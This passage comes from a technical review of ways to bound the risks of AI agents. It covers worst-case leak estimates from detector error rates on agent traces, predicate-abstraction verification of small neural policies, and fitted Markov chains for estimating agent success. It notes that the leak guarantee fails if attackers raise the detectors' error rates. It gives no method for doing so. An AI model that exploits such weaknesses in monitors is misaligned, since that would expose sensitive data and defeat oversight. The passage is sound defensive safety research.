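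These results show that the simplified calculation comes close to the exact worst case, but they don't show how many real leaks it would prevent. The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random, added a final data-sharing step to the Intercode traces, and left out traces too complex for the exact calculation. The simulation was also at a disadvantage because the correct answer was defined as the worst case.

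The guarantee is only as good as its inputs:

- The limits on error rates must be right. Engineers can get them by testing each tool on labelled examples and calculating a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, but the examples have to resemble the data the agent will handle.
- Attackers must not be able to make the tools fail more often.
- Someone must describe correctly what every command does with sensitive data. This is easy for copying a file and very hard for a script that the agent has just written.

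The worst-case estimate can become useless on long traces. If an agent combines ten files that each have a 10% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk that at least one is sensitive is 100%. The risk is 65% if the files are independent, and 10% if they are either all sensitive or all harmless. The method can use known dependencies like this last one to lower its worst-case estimate.

The result also applies only to the action the agent is about to take, whereas a Markov chain forecasts what the agent will do after that.

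### Sound abstraction of small neural networks

The PASS tool described earlier groups a program's states by predicates and never underestimates a risk. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends this approach to programs in which a neural network chooses the actions. The model includes an action in an abstract state if a solver finds that the network would choose it in at least one of the concrete states grouped into that abstract state.

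The resulting model may contain dangerous paths that the network would never take, so the algorithm adds predicates by counterexample-guided refinement, from which TriCEGAR gets its name. It stops when the upper and lower bounds on the risk are close together or when it runs out of time. These bounds also cover situations that have never occurred, which a chain fitted to logs does not.

Vinzent and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons on planning puzzles. With 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each case, their algorithm completed the analysis in 16 of 32 cases. In one of them, a network that stacks four blocks, it took about two hours to show that the risk was between 17% and 19%. In ten of the unfinished cases, it established only that the risk was at least 10%. General model checkers did much worse. Storm solved one case, and the others, including PRISM, solved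 none.

This method is far from able to analyse a language model directly, because language models have billions of parameters. But the networks that language models wrote in Gross's experiments had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, which is within the range that Vinzent and colleagues tested. A team could try the method on a small policy written by a language model if the environment has too many states to list. They would still need a formal model of the environment, as with the method for memoryless agents.

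### Where a fitted chain is still useful

A chain that has passed the tests of fit is a reasonable choice when counting can't answer the question and no formal model of the environment exists. One such question is how often the agent would succeed with a step budget longer than the logged runs. The team should check the chain's estimate with a few longer runs.

Counting is often enough for decisions made partway through a run. To estimate the risk of failure from a common state, an engineer can count how many of the runs that reached it failed. This doesn't assume the Markov property, so it avoids the Markov chain's error about stuck runs in the alternative log.

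The chain is more useful for rare states. Suppose five of the coding agent's runs had a merge conflict, all five then moved to "patch, tests fail", and three eventually succeeded. Counting gives 60%, with an exact interval of 15% to 95%. The chain gives 72.2%, because it also uses the 400 visits to "patch, tests fail". This is a better estimate only if runs that have had a merge conflict do as well from that state as other runs.

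Chains can also help to locate bottlenecks. The log shows that 20 of the coding agent's 70 failures occurred in "no patch" and 50 in "patch, tests fail", but not how many of these runs would succeed if they could continue. In the chain, preventing every failure in "no patch" would raise the success rate by 7 percentage points, not 10, because some of those runs would fail later. Preventing every failure in "patch, tests fail" would raise it by the full 25 points.

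Such estimates are most valuable when new runs are expensive. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* calls this use of a chain a "screening calculation". A team needs about 330 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 65% to 75%. Testing six possible improvements against the current agent would therefore take about 2,300 runs. If the team uses the chain to pick the two most promising improvements and tests only those, it needs about 1,000. A poor chain might make the team overlook the best improvement, but the team would still use the new runs to decide whether to release either of the two it picked.
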